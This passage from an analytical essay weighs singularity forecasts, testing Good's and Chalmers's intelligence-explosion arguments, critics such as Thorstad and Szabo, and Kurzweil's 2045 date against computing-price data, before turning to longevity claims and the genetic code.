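*What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) describes the failure in more detail and calls it the "Age of Failed Dreams". In this scenario, nobody learns to write software that makes use of the new hardware, and large automation projects fail so completely that people have to abandon them. Customers then lose interest in faster chips, manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law ends even though physics would have allowed it to continue. By 2040, nerds in old people's homes are asking why the singularity hasn't happened.

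This is a useful warning that hardware trends could end for lack of buyers long before they reach a physical limit. It does not describe the present, though, because AI software has greatly increased demand for computing.

Vinge then described three long-run futures without a singularity. In one, environmental stress pushes countries back into nuclear confrontation, and civilization ends on a "bad afternoon". In another, population falls peacefully and everyone gets a high standard of living. The last is a cycle of disasters and recoveries. Vinge considered it the most probable of the three, according to *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* (2007), a summary of the talk by its host, the Long Now Foundation. He recommended research on longer lives and self-sufficient settlements away from Earth as protection.

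Vinge still called the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome, and used the same wording in 2010. That is a weaker claim than saying it will probably happen. If the chances were 60 per cent for a catastrophe, 25 per cent for a singularity and 15 per cent for everything else, his statement would be true even though the singularity would be unlikely.

### When improvement speeds up

Good's fourth step needs an account of how fast the improvements come. Let *A* be the ability of the best machines and *E* the research effort spent on improving them. Economists often use a model in which ability grows at a proportional rate of

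*g* = *cE*^*λ* / *A*^*β*

where *c* is a constant. The exponent *λ* measures the return to research effort: twice the effort multiplies the growth rate by 2^*λ*. The exponent *β* measures how much harder ideas get. With effort held constant, each doubling of ability divides the growth rate by 2^*β*.

As long as people do the research, effort grows only as fast as companies and governments hire researchers. If machines do it, effort grows with the machines' ability. If effort grows in proportion to *A*, the growth rate varies as *A*^(*λ*−*β*), and each doubling takes 2^(*β*−*λ*) times as long as the last. This is the equation von Foerster used for population, with *λ* − *β* in place of his 1/*k*.

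The table assumes that the first doubling takes one year.

| *λ* − *β* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings | Infinitely many doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.81 times as long | 8 weeks | 4.7 years | 5.3 years |
| 0 | Equally long | 1 year | 10 years | Never |
| −0.3 | 1.23 times as long | 6.5 years | 30 years | Never |

With *λ* − *β* at 0.3, growth is hyperbolic, and ability would reach infinity after 5.3 years if physics allowed it. With −0.3, each doubling takes longer than the one before, so there is no explosion, but progress continues. Ten doublings, which make a machine about a thousand times better, would take about 30 years, well within the lifetime of most adults. A forecast that superintelligence is near could therefore be right even without an intelligence explosion, provided that the first doubling is quick.

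Chalmers gives a more extreme example, in which a machine needs two years to design a successor that thinks twice as fast. The successor needs one year for the same work, the next machine six months, and so on, which puts infinitely many generations into four years. This corresponds to *λ* − *β* = 1. Chalmers accepts that physical law would eventually stop the process, but thinks human brains are probably not close to that point.

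### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers restated Good's argument in three premises: there will be AI at the human level, then AI above it, then AI as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. He added the condition "absent defeaters", where defeaters include disasters, a decision not to build the machines, and deliberate prevention. Vinge also made an exception for catastrophe, but he thought competition would make any attempt at prevention fail.

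Getting from the first premise to the second requires a method of building AI that people can keep improving. Chalmers notes that some methods might not qualify. For example, a perfect copy of a human brain is only as clever as the original, so more accurate copying won't help. Machine learning is a better candidate, since researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

His last premise depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He says this could fail if, for example, a 10 per cent gain in one generation led to only 5 per cent in the next, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The gains would never quite end, but even compounded they would produce machines only about 21 per cent better than the one that started the series. Returns diminish much more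 severely here than in the −0.3 row of the table, where ability keeps growing without limit.

Chalmers offers very little evidence for the thesis. He says that Alan Turing, who helped found computing, was only slightly better at design than an average person, but that this small difference allowed him to design a computer when the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that one case from the beginning of computing cannot show what happens after many rounds of improvement, when the easy discoveries have already been made. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, so greater intelligence can exist without greater design ability.

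Both objections are right about the Turing example, but Chalmers had better answers in his own paper. The thesis only has to hold for enough steps to reach superintelligence, and he suggests a hundred as an illustration. The argument also doesn't need a single quantity called intelligence. It can start from any ability that helps to build systems with more of it, such as programming, provided that other abilities we care about improve along with it. This also weakens Thorstad's second objection, because someone can make the argument about design ability from the start. But this version still doesn't establish how large the gains would be.

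### Thorstad and Bloom on harder ideas

Thorstad argues more broadly that the singularity requires exponential or hyperbolic growth to continue over several orders of magnitude, and that such an unusual claim requires unusually strong evidence. He has in mind growth of roughly a hundredfold to a thousandfold beyond the human level, or seven to ten doublings. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, he points out, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years. He considers that too slow for an intelligence explosion, though it would be fast enough for a near-term forecast.

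Thorstad's main argument is that research is like fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States; by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Stricter safety rules explain part of that fall, but the pattern also appears in fields with no comparable regulator. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb examined computer chips in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) and, as Thorstad reports, found that research productivity fell by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014. Chipmakers kept Moore's law going only by putting far more people and money into research.

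Thorstad is right that the growing difficulty of research comes from the problem itself, so replacing human researchers with machines would not remove it. But in Good's argument, each advance also increases the research effort available for the next one. In the model, *β* represents falling research productivity, and progress still accelerates if research effort grows fast enough to outweigh it.

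Bloom's figure can be used to estimate how fast that is. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Research effort rose eighteenfold over those doublings, so each one took about 14 per cent more effort than the last. That makes *β* about a fifth of *λ*. If machines designed the chips, and each doubling of the transistor count increased their research effort by more than 14 per cent, chip progress would speed up. The best-known evidence that ideas are getting harder to find therefore implies a fairly low threshold for an explosion.

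But doubling a computer's transistors doesn't double its research ability. Thorstad observes that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, a 33-million-fold increase, and hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. If research ability rises only very slowly with hardware, even 14 per cent could be out of reach.

He supports this with evidence from games, where exponential growth in computing has produced only linear gains in Elo ratings, the scores that rank chess and Go players. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Elo is a logarithmic scale. Every 400 points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a program that gains 100 points a year improves its odds exponentially. Chalmers similarly concedes that if his own argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some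 other scale, such as a logarithmic one. The argument requires a measure of how much a better machine speeds up the research itself. The AI Futures Project takes a step in that direction by measuring programmers' speed-up.

Thorstad also expects bottlenecks, similar to Jones and Tonetti's weak links. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations. Transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom. This is a strong objection to any explosion that depends on new chips arriving within weeks. It does not apply in the same way to Forethought's software loop, although researchers still need computing power to test their ideas.

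Thorstad suggests that computer scientists have worked on search algorithms and neural networks for so long that software may already be close to the best achievable performance. But *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, estimated that the computing power language models need to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. That rate suggests the field is not close to its limit, though part of the progress came from hiring many more researchers.

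Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought replied more directly in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025). They accepted that ideas get harder to find and tried to estimate whether returns in AI software are large enough to outweigh this, which in the terms used here requires the ratio *λ*/*β* to be above 1. Their central estimate was a little above 1, and the range ran from well below 1 to above 3. Good's fourth step may therefore hold for software, at least at first, but the evidence doesn't make it certain. The ratio could also fall as software approaches its limits, in which case growth would level off in an S-curve.

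### Szabo on simulation and experiment

Vinge also expected rapid progress because machines could simulate the world quickly. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, but humans can imagine the consequences of an action before trying it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expected machines to run such simulations faster still. The computer scientist Nick Szabo, who worked with evolutionary algorithms, criticized this assumption. Such algorithms generate many designs, test each one and build on the best. Unless somebody tests the designs in the real world, the algorithm can learn only what its simulation gets right, and simulations of most real situations leave out a great deal.

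Szabo's example was the work of John Koza, a pioneer of programs that evolve other programs. By Szabo's count, about twenty years of this research had produced about twenty useful inventions, mostly in electronic circuits, which are easy to simulate. He thought using the method to improve itself was hopeless, because researchers can only find out how well a new version evolves programs by running it. He expected large gains where simulation works well, small gains elsewhere, and no runaway improvement.

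Szabo also argued that specialized programs would beat any general intelligence in the marketplace, much as specialized workers and firms do in a modern economy. Chalmers's version of the argument is compatible with this, since a program that specializes in AI research is enough to start the process. The success of language models has weakened Szabo's point. A single model can now write code, translate and prove theorems, and it learned much of this from text recording what people found out about the real world, so it did not have to begin with a simulation.

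The point about self-improvement is much weaker for AI research. A new training method is software, so an AI system can test it directly by running it, without a simulation or a laboratory. Each test takes time and computing power, which limits how quickly each cycle of self-improvement can happen. Mathematics doesn't need a laboratory either, because a computer can check a proof.

The objection is much stronger for medicine and materials. A superintelligence could choose better experiments, notice more in the results and avoid many dead ends, but it would still have to wait for cells to grow and patients to age. How long depends on how much of biology it could work out from existing data, and Good's argument gives no way to estimate that. An editor of the 1962 volume made a similar point in a note at the end of Good's essay, warning that some problems, such as those in psychical research,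 might take even a very good artificial intelligence a very long time.

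## Kurzweil's date of 2045

Ray Kurzweil calculated a year for the singularity from the same trend in computer hardware that Vinge had used to set a range of years. He gave a number for each step, so readers can compare his calculation with what computing has cost since.

### The law of accelerating returns

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil argued that every evolutionary process builds on its own results. Better computers help engineers design better ones, and as computers become more cost-effective, people invest more in improving them. He applied this idea to biology as well as technology and called it the law of accelerating returns.

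Kurzweil's main evidence was a graph of 49 calculating machines from the twentieth century, showing how many calculations per second each offered for $1,000. The machines used, in succession, electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. He concluded that the growth rate was itself growing exponentially.

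He also offered a small model. Let *V* be computing power per dollar, which he assumes is proportional to what engineers know about building computers. If they learn at a rate proportional to *V*, then d*V*/d*t* = *kV*, which is ordinary exponential growth. If spending on computing also grows exponentially at a rate *n*, the equation becomes d*V*/d*t* = *k*e^(*nt*)*V*, and growth keeps speeding up. The solution printed in the essay contains a slip that makes growth too slow, but the formula he fitted to the data has the right form:

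*C* = 10^(6 × 3.4^((*y* − 1900)/100) − 11)

Here *C* is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys in year *y*.

The model leaves out the growing difficulty of research. Bloom and colleagues found that chip research effort rose eighteenfold. If the model were right, this rise should have made progress much faster, but it only kept Moore's law going.

Kurzweil extended the law to information technology in general, and the fall in the cost of DNA sequencing supports him. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* objects that he chose examples that fit and ignored the many technologies that don't. Airliners, for instance, fly no faster than they did in the 1960s. Even one of the curves in his 2005 book, processor clock speed, flattened around the time the book came out.

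### From computing prices to a date

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing capacity so that he could compare computers with people. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he scaled up from computer models of particular brain regions, such as those that process sound, and got 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶. He used the higher figure. Simulating the detailed behaviour of every neuron would take about 10¹⁹, but he thought a machine could do the brain's work without that much detail. At 10¹⁶ each, ten billion people have a combined capacity of 10²⁶ calculations per second.

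The argument for 2045 then runs as follows:

1. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, as much as all human brains together.
2. The world will spend about $10¹² a year on computing, which is a billion times $1,000.
3. Each year's new computers will therefore perform 10³⁵ calculations per second.
4. That is a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

The multiplication is correct, but the price in step 1 does not fit the rest of the book. Kurzweil expects $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s. Reaching 10²⁶ by 2045 would then take 30 doublings in about 13 years, or one every five months. He also gives 10²⁰ for the early 2030s, assuming specialized chips and the use of idle computers on the internet. Even from there, computing power per dollar would have to double every eight months, although he describes the trend as roughly one doubling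 a year. A few pages earlier, he says $1,000 of computing will exceed all human brains by 2050. His formula from 2001 gives 2.4 × 10²⁴ for 2045, which would make the year's new computers 24 million times as powerful as humanity rather than a billion times.

His spending figures also differ. In the chapter on the date, he says that the world spends more than $100 billion a year on computing and will reach $1 trillion by 2030, but in the book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), he puts spending at about $1 trillion already. At one doubling a year, a factor of ten moves the date by only a little more than three years. Kurzweil makes the same point about his brain estimate, but it holds only as long as the doublings come quickly.

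AI Impacts identified other gaps. The argument compares one year's production of computers with all existing brains, although this makes little difference if computers last only a few years. More importantly, the calculation covers only hardware. Kurzweil argues elsewhere that researchers will learn how the brain works in time to write the software, but he never measures that progress in years to show that it will keep up with the hardware.

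### What computing cost in 2025

According to Epoch AI, the average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought about 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second, which is the number of calculations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each. With the 8-bit arithmetic common in AI, $1,000 therefore bought about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second. This figure is fair to compare with Kurzweil's projections because they assumed the simple calculations that neural networks use.

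Epoch AI found that the amount of computing a dollar buys had doubled every 1.7 years since 2023. The table extends that trend and compares it with Kurzweil's forecasts.

| Calculations per second for $1,000 | Kurzweil's 2001 formula | Kurzweil's 2005 book | Epoch AI's data and trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁶ | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ |
| 2032 | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| 2045 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁶ | 4 × 10¹⁷ |

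In 2025, computing was nearly 60 times more expensive than the book had forecast and nearly 300 times more expensive than the formula implied. If the recent trend continues, $1 trillion of computers in 2045 will have about four times the capacity of all human brains, and $1,000 will not buy 10²⁶ calculations per second until about 2092.

Kurzweil does not accept that the trend has fallen behind. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he wrote that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005 and that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity". Doubling every year from 2005 to 2023 would have multiplied that amount by 262,000. His figure corresponds to a doubling every sixteen months, so the growth rate has fallen since 2001, although his theory required it to rise. *Super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* also describes the old trend as essentially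 unbroken through 2023. A hundredfold shortfall is easy to overlook on a graph that covers nearly twenty powers of ten.

The price of computing has fallen enormously, and Kurzweil was right that it would keep falling when transistors became harder to shrink. He expected circuits made from carbon nanotubes, or some other three-dimensional technology, to take over. Instead, chipmakers designed silicon chips specifically for the arithmetic of neural networks, an approach he had mentioned as a shortcut.

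Kurzweil's low estimate for the brain, 10¹⁴, would mean that $1,000 already buys hardware with the capacity of a brain. That helps the forecast of human-level AI but does not fix the arithmetic behind 2045. At that estimate, $1 trillion of computers in 2045 would have about 400 times the capacity of humanity, far less than a billion times.

Extra spending can make up for slower price falls, at least for a while. In 2025, buyers spent about $196 billion on the AI chips that Epoch AI tracks. According to a January 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's AI computing capacity is doubling every seven months. If that pace continued and prices kept falling at their current rate, spending on chips would exceed world economic output before the mid-2030s. Superhuman AI might design much better chips before then and make prices fall faster again, but past prices cannot show when that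 would happen.

### The milestone chart

The best-known picture in Kurzweil's 2005 book is the chart "Countdown to Singularity" in the first chapter, *The Six Epochs*. It shows major events from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis gives how long ago each event happened and the vertical axis gives the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall close to a straight line. Two billion years passed between the origin of life and complex cells, but only fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

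The biologist PZ Myers objected on his blog *Pharyngula* in 2009 that Kurzweil had chosen the events to fit. The chart makes this plausible. Telephone, electricity and radio share one point, while the personal computer has its own. Many of the older events are stages in human ancestry, so a history of birds would use different dates. These stages are mammals, primates, apes, the human family, the genus *Homo*, *Homo sapiens* and *Homo sapiens sapiens*. Each group lies inside the one before it, so the dates must get closer to the present as the list narrows to modern humans.

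Kurzweil anticipated this objection in his book. He plotted fifteen lists of key events, from sources including *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same line. The physicist Theodore Modis, who wrote two of the fifteen lists, also merged similar events into 28 "canonical milestones" and got the same result.

So the line does not depend on Kurzweil's taste. It could still depend on a bias that all the compilers share, since they all know far more about recent events than about distant ones. Suppose someone remembers one event from 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000, one from 100 and one from 10. The gaps are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, and they lie on a straight line even if history never accelerated.

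The writer Kevin Kelly made a related objection in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (The Technium, 2006). The horizontal axis of Kurzweil's chart counts backwards from the day someone draws it, so a straight line always heads towards that day. Someone who drew the chart in 1800 would have concluded that the singularity was about to happen. The blogger Kevin Drum had already extended the line to the present in *The Singularity* (2005), where it implied a major invention about once a week.

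In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) called Drum's extension "utterly invalid", because nobody can extend a line on a chart with a logarithmic time axis. He said the chart was only meant to show that change had accelerated. This is a good answer to Drum, but it also means that the chart provides no support for 2045. The chart could not have supported that date anyway, because moving the end point from 2005 to 2045 shifts an event from a thousand years ago by only 4 per cent, which is invisible at that scale.

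Kurzweil also claimed that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century will contain roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, the historian Michael Bess thinks this leads to absurdity. He starts from Kurzweil's statement that the next twenty years' worth of progress would take fourteen years and the following twenty years' worth would take seven, and he continues the halving. If the halving never stopped, infinitely many of these steps would be complete by 2028. But doubling the rate every decade doesn't produce that series. The steps take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and their total grows without limit, so there is no final date. A more serious problem is that nobody has a unit for measuring progress, so nobody can check whether the rate has doubled.

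### The knee of the curve

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, criticized Kurzweil's reasoning at a 2006 conference on the singularity. He said that a trend in technology is not a law like the laws of physics, and that exponential curves have no "knee" at which they suddenly take off.

In his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil conceded that an exponential looks the same everywhere, but he argued that its effects change as it grows. When the network that became the internet grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Its later growth from 10 million to 80 million was the same in percentage terms but affected society far more. Fourmilab's *Books by Kurzweil, Ray* defends the knee in a similar way, arguing that people judge a technology by fixed standards and so see a sudden change when it passes them.

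This is a reasonable defence. A language model that gets 95 per cent of a task right can change a profession, while one that gets 30 per cent right is mostly a curiosity. But the knee then depends on how well the task must be done, so a forecaster has to know how much computing that requires before using the curve to predict a date.

The behaviour of AI programs has changed Hofstadter's mind about the timing, though not about the curve. He used to think machines were unlikely to rival human thought for a very long time, perhaps centuries. In interviews in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, he said that his core beliefs were collapsing and that AI might soon leave human intelligence far behind.

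### S-curves and overdue milestones

Kurzweil knows that exponential growth eventually stops. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote *The Singularity Is Far*, credited him with this but doubted that so many of his curves would last. To show how distant the physical limit is, Kurzweil cites the physicist Seth Lloyd, who calculated that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Reaching that limit would mean converting the computer's entire mass into energy, as in a thermonuclear explosion, which Kurzweil admits would have to be carefully contained. The limit does not rule out anything in the 2045 forecast, but it does not show that engineers can get anywhere near it at an affordable price.

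Modis thinks the ceilings are much closer. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) argued that all natural growth follows S-curves. By the time growth reaches 13 per cent of its ceiling, an exponential is 15 per cent higher than the matching S-curve, so a trend that still looks exponential should be below that point. Modis also assumed that a trend below roughly a tenth of its ceiling cannot have a serious effect on society. If Kurzweil's trends looked exponential but had already begun to transform society, they had to be near a tenth of their ceilings, with about seven to fourteen times as far to go.

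His assumption about society fails for computing. Computers had plainly changed society by 2005, and a dollar has bought thousands of times more computing since then. Modis also made specific predictions, and several turned out badly:

- He expected three more generations of chips to raise the number of transistors by less than a factor of eight. The leading Intel processor he mentions had about 3 billion, and by 2022 the best chips had 114 billion.
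- He put the ceiling for internet use at 72 per cent of people in the United States. It is now above 90 per cent.
- He expected American economic growth to slow progressively from 2013. It has since been at least as fast, on average, as in the decade before.

Modis is right that no real process grows exponentially forever, and that a succession of S-curves, like Kurzweil's five methods of computing, can together form a larger S-curve. World population, his best example, is still growing, though at a falling percentage rate, as it would on an S-curve. But fitting an S-curve to data from well below the ceiling is just as unreliable as fitting an exponential, and Modis placed his ceilings far too low.

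Modis also argued from the milestones. If they kept arriving on an exponential schedule, 2025 alone should have brought more of them than the whole twentieth century. Twenty years after his original forecasts, Modis, in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, checked a version of that schedule with milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and found that none had occurred. Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity* reports that on his own S-curve, change peaked around 1990. The next milestone on that curve was due in about 2033, perhaps as a cluster of advances in AI, robotics and biology.

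Modis's test is unconvincing because its result, like that of Kurzweil's chart, depends on who picks the milestones. Someone else could name the smartphone in 2007, and the breakthrough of deep neural networks and the gene-editing tool CRISPR in 2012. Modis treats the transistor as a milestone partly because we know what came of it, but in 2015 nobody could know what would come of deep learning.

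### Allen's complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, published by *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves accepted that hardware might keep improving but denied that software would follow. They argued that researchers would need a detailed scientific understanding of human thought before they could write software as capable as a human mind, and that such understanding does not grow exponentially. The more scientists learn about a natural system, the more special cases and new theories they need, which slows progress. Allen and Greaves called this the "complexity brake", and they expected people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

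Kurzweil replied in the same magazine about a week later. He pointed out that scientific laws often describe the combined result of many unpredictable events. For example, the laws of thermodynamics predict the behaviour of a gas even though nobody can predict the path of one molecule. In the same way, he argued, the overall trend in technology is smooth even though single inventions may be unpredictable.

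On software, Kurzweil cited a benchmark problem in production planning that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988, but took about one minute in 2003, a 43-million-fold improvement. Faster hardware contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms about 43,000. He also argued that the brain repeats the same patterns many times, and that its design must be fairly simple because the genome is small.

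The analogy with gas is weaker than Kurzweil suggests. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, so their random differences cancel almost completely. Computing has had only five or six major methods, too few for their differences to cancel as reliably. The planning benchmark is evidence that software can improve faster than hardware, but it covers one well-defined mathematical problem, and no similar measure existed for human-level intelligence.

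Both sides were wrong about the brain's role in AI progress. Kurzweil expected a detailed understanding of every brain region by 2025, and a list of his forecasts in Computerwoche, a German computing magazine, includes computers simulating the entire human brain by the same year. Neuroscientists are far from either, so the complexity brake describes their field quite well. But AI advanced without that knowledge. Researchers trained large neural networks on huge amounts of text, and the networks acquired abilities that nobody had to understand in advance. Kurzweil had mentioned that computers might learn by reading the world's literature, though he considered copying the brain the most compelling route.

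### Human-level AI by 2029

Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 has held up better than the arithmetic behind his date of 2045. He first made the 2029 forecast in 1999, and few specialists agreed. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI research, 41 per cent of those polled thought computers would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 per cent thought they never would.

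By late 2026, AI systems could prove theorems that specialists had failed to prove for decades, and could often finish programming jobs that take a skilled person a day or more. Kurzweil's forecast that AI will match humans at most intellectual work by 2029 now looks mainstream. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him making the stronger claim that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". If that includes rewiring an old house or looking after a toddler, which require a capable robot as well as an intelligent program, 2029 is much less likely.

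In 2002 Kurzweil made a formal bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029, with each man staking $10,000. Their test is far harder than the usual version, because three judges each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found in 2025 that judges in five-minute conversations took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time when the researchers had instructed it to adopt a persona.

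Kurzweil himself points out that to pass the test, a program would have to hide abilities that people lack, because instantly solving any mathematical problem would reveal that it was a machine. Kapor could therefore win the bet even if AI had surpassed people at most intellectual work.

Kurzweil got the date roughly right but was partly wrong about how it would happen. Hardware was much more expensive than he expected, and brain research contributed little. Higher spending made up much of the difference. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) reports that the computing used to train leading AI systems grew 4.6-fold a year from 2010, while the computing that a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold a year, doubling every 2.5 years. The remaining 3.5-fold annual growth came mainly from larger budgets and longer training. This fits his claim that people invest more in a technology as it becomes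 more useful, but it fits less well with his claim that such dates can be predicted from the price curve.

### Kurzweil's scores for his own predictions

In 2010 Kurzweil reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 from his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He counted 115 as entirely correct and 12 as essentially correct, together 86 per cent, and 3 as wrong.

Independent judges rated Kurzweil's predictions less favorably than he did. Stuart Armstrong, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, had volunteers assess the predictions for 2009, and they judged somewhat under half true or mostly true. When he repeated the exercise with the predictions for 2019, the results were considerably worse, and more than half were judged clearly false. Getting nearly half of a long list of specific ten-year predictions right is still respectable. But the decline at twenty years matters more for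 the 2045 forecast, because that date was forty years away when Kurzweil named it.

Part of the disagreement comes from vague wording. In *Accelerating Intelligence*, Kurzweil predicted that "By 2009, computers will disappear" and that glasses and contact lenses would project images directly onto the retina. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* observes that if he did not mean "disappear" literally, he was predicting only that digital devices would get smaller, smarter and more popular. It also complains that many of his predictions have so many loopholes that they "border on the unfalsifiable".

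An exchange in 2003 is more revealing because it had a clear deadline. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, predicted that within fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they want without gaining weight. Kurzweil replied that it would take five to ten years. Eighteen years later, in 2021, American regulators approved semaglutide for weight loss, which works mainly by making people want less food. Neither man described that kind of drug, but its arrival suggests that Watson's estimate was too long and Kurzweil's too short. Kurzweil's forecasts of computing prices also expected progress too soon.

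### Dates within a lifetime

Some critics suspect that forecasters choose dates they can hope to live to see. Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, noticed in the early 1990s that several male colleagues expected mind uploading to become possible at about the time they would reach old age. The journalist Joel Garreau later made a similar observation, and Kevin Kelly named the pattern the Maes–Garreau law.

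Kurzweil only partly fits the suspicion that forecasters choose dates within their own lifetimes. He was born in February 1948, according to a short biography by Porsche, so he will be 81 for most of 2029 and 97 for most of 2045. An American man of his age in 2005 could expect to live until about 80. His 2029 date for human-level AI is therefore near the end of an ordinary lifetime, but his 2045 date for the singularity is well after it. The later date fits the suspicion only if one takes into account his expectation that medicine will keep him alive much longer.

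Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the Maes–Garreau law more widely in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They collected 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI and compared the dates with each forecaster's life expectancy. The dates did not cluster around the time when the forecasters could expect to die, so the study did not support the law. Experts and non-experts gave similar dates, and more than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years in the future, whenever they were made. This pattern is a good reason to distrust a forecast of "about twenty years" that comes without an argument. It counts less against Kurzweil, who has kept to 2029 as his date for human-level AI since 1999.

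Others compare the singularity with religious prophecy. Kelly thinks it closely parallels the Rapture, in which believers pass into eternal life without dying. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* uses the phrase "rapture of the geeks" and calls the movement a cult. The hopes are similar, and people who badly want something to be true tend to examine the evidence less strictly. But the resemblance does not show that the forecast is false. In a talk recorded in LifeArchitect's *Ray Kurzweil*, Kurzweil says he arrived at the forecast by tracking computing power to time the release of his inventions. His price forecasts were also precise enough that they could have been proved wrong.

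Kurzweil still forecasts the singularity for 2045, 19 years from now, but he has reduced the change he expects by then. He used to say that we would multiply our intelligence a billionfold by 2045, and his 2024 book says "many millions-fold". Religious groups often keep a prophecy and reinterpret the event too, but they do so after the predicted day has passed without incident.

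## Reprogramming the body, and the difference between genome and genetic code

Kurzweil's hope of living to see the singularity depends on medicine. In *Reprogramming Biology*, a July 2006 *Scientific American* article, he compared our roughly 23,000 genes to software programs that have hardly changed in thousands of years, and argued that scientists were acquiring the tools to rewrite them. Because he saw biology becoming an information technology, he expected the law of accelerating returns to apply to it, making its tools a thousand times more capable in less than a decade and a billion times more capable in 25 years. Within 15 years, he wrote, "we will be adding more than a year annually to remaining life expectancy".

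That would have happened by 2021. Supporters of life extension call this point "longevity escape velocity", because from then on a person's expected date of death moves at least a year later with every year that passes. Kurzweil has since moved the date. In his 2024 book he put it at 2030, according to Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024). In an October 2025 lecture he said "roughly 2032" and added that the gains would start with people who are most diligent about their health, according to MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress*. He still held to 2032 in June 2026, according to Business Today (2026). The date was fifteen years away when the article appeared, and twenty years later it is six years away.

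Kurzweil was right that reading DNA would get much cheaper. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, sequencing a human genome cost about $10 million in 2006 and about $500 in 2022, so the cost halved about every 13 months. But he also assumed that cheap reading and editing would lead to control of the body at a similar pace. That assumption is much harder to support, and a common confusion about the word "code" makes it seem more plausible than it is.

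### Sixty-four codons and three billion letters

DNA is a long chain of four chemical letters, A, C, G and T. Proteins, which do most of the work in a cell, are chains of amino acids, and there are 20 standard kinds. To make a protein, the cell copies a gene into RNA and reads the copy three letters at a time. Each group of three is a codon, and the genetic code is the table that matches codons to amino acids. For example, part of the gene for haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, reads ACT CCT GAG:

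| Codon, in DNA letters | Amino acid |
|---|---|
| ACT | Threonine |
| CCT | Proline |
| GAG | Glutamic acid |

People with sickle-cell disease have GTG in place of that GAG, and the cell translates GTG as valine. This single change makes haemoglobin molecules stick together and bends red blood cells out of shape. People with and without the disease have the same genetic code, but their genomes differ.

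Four letters in groups of three give 64 codons. Each codon has one of 21 meanings: one of the 20 amino acids, or "stop", which ends the protein. Writing down the whole genetic code therefore takes 64 × log₂ 21 bits, or about 280. The genome is an organism's whole DNA sequence. One set of human chromosomes has about three billion letters. At two bits each, that is about six billion bits, some 20 million times as much as the genetic code.

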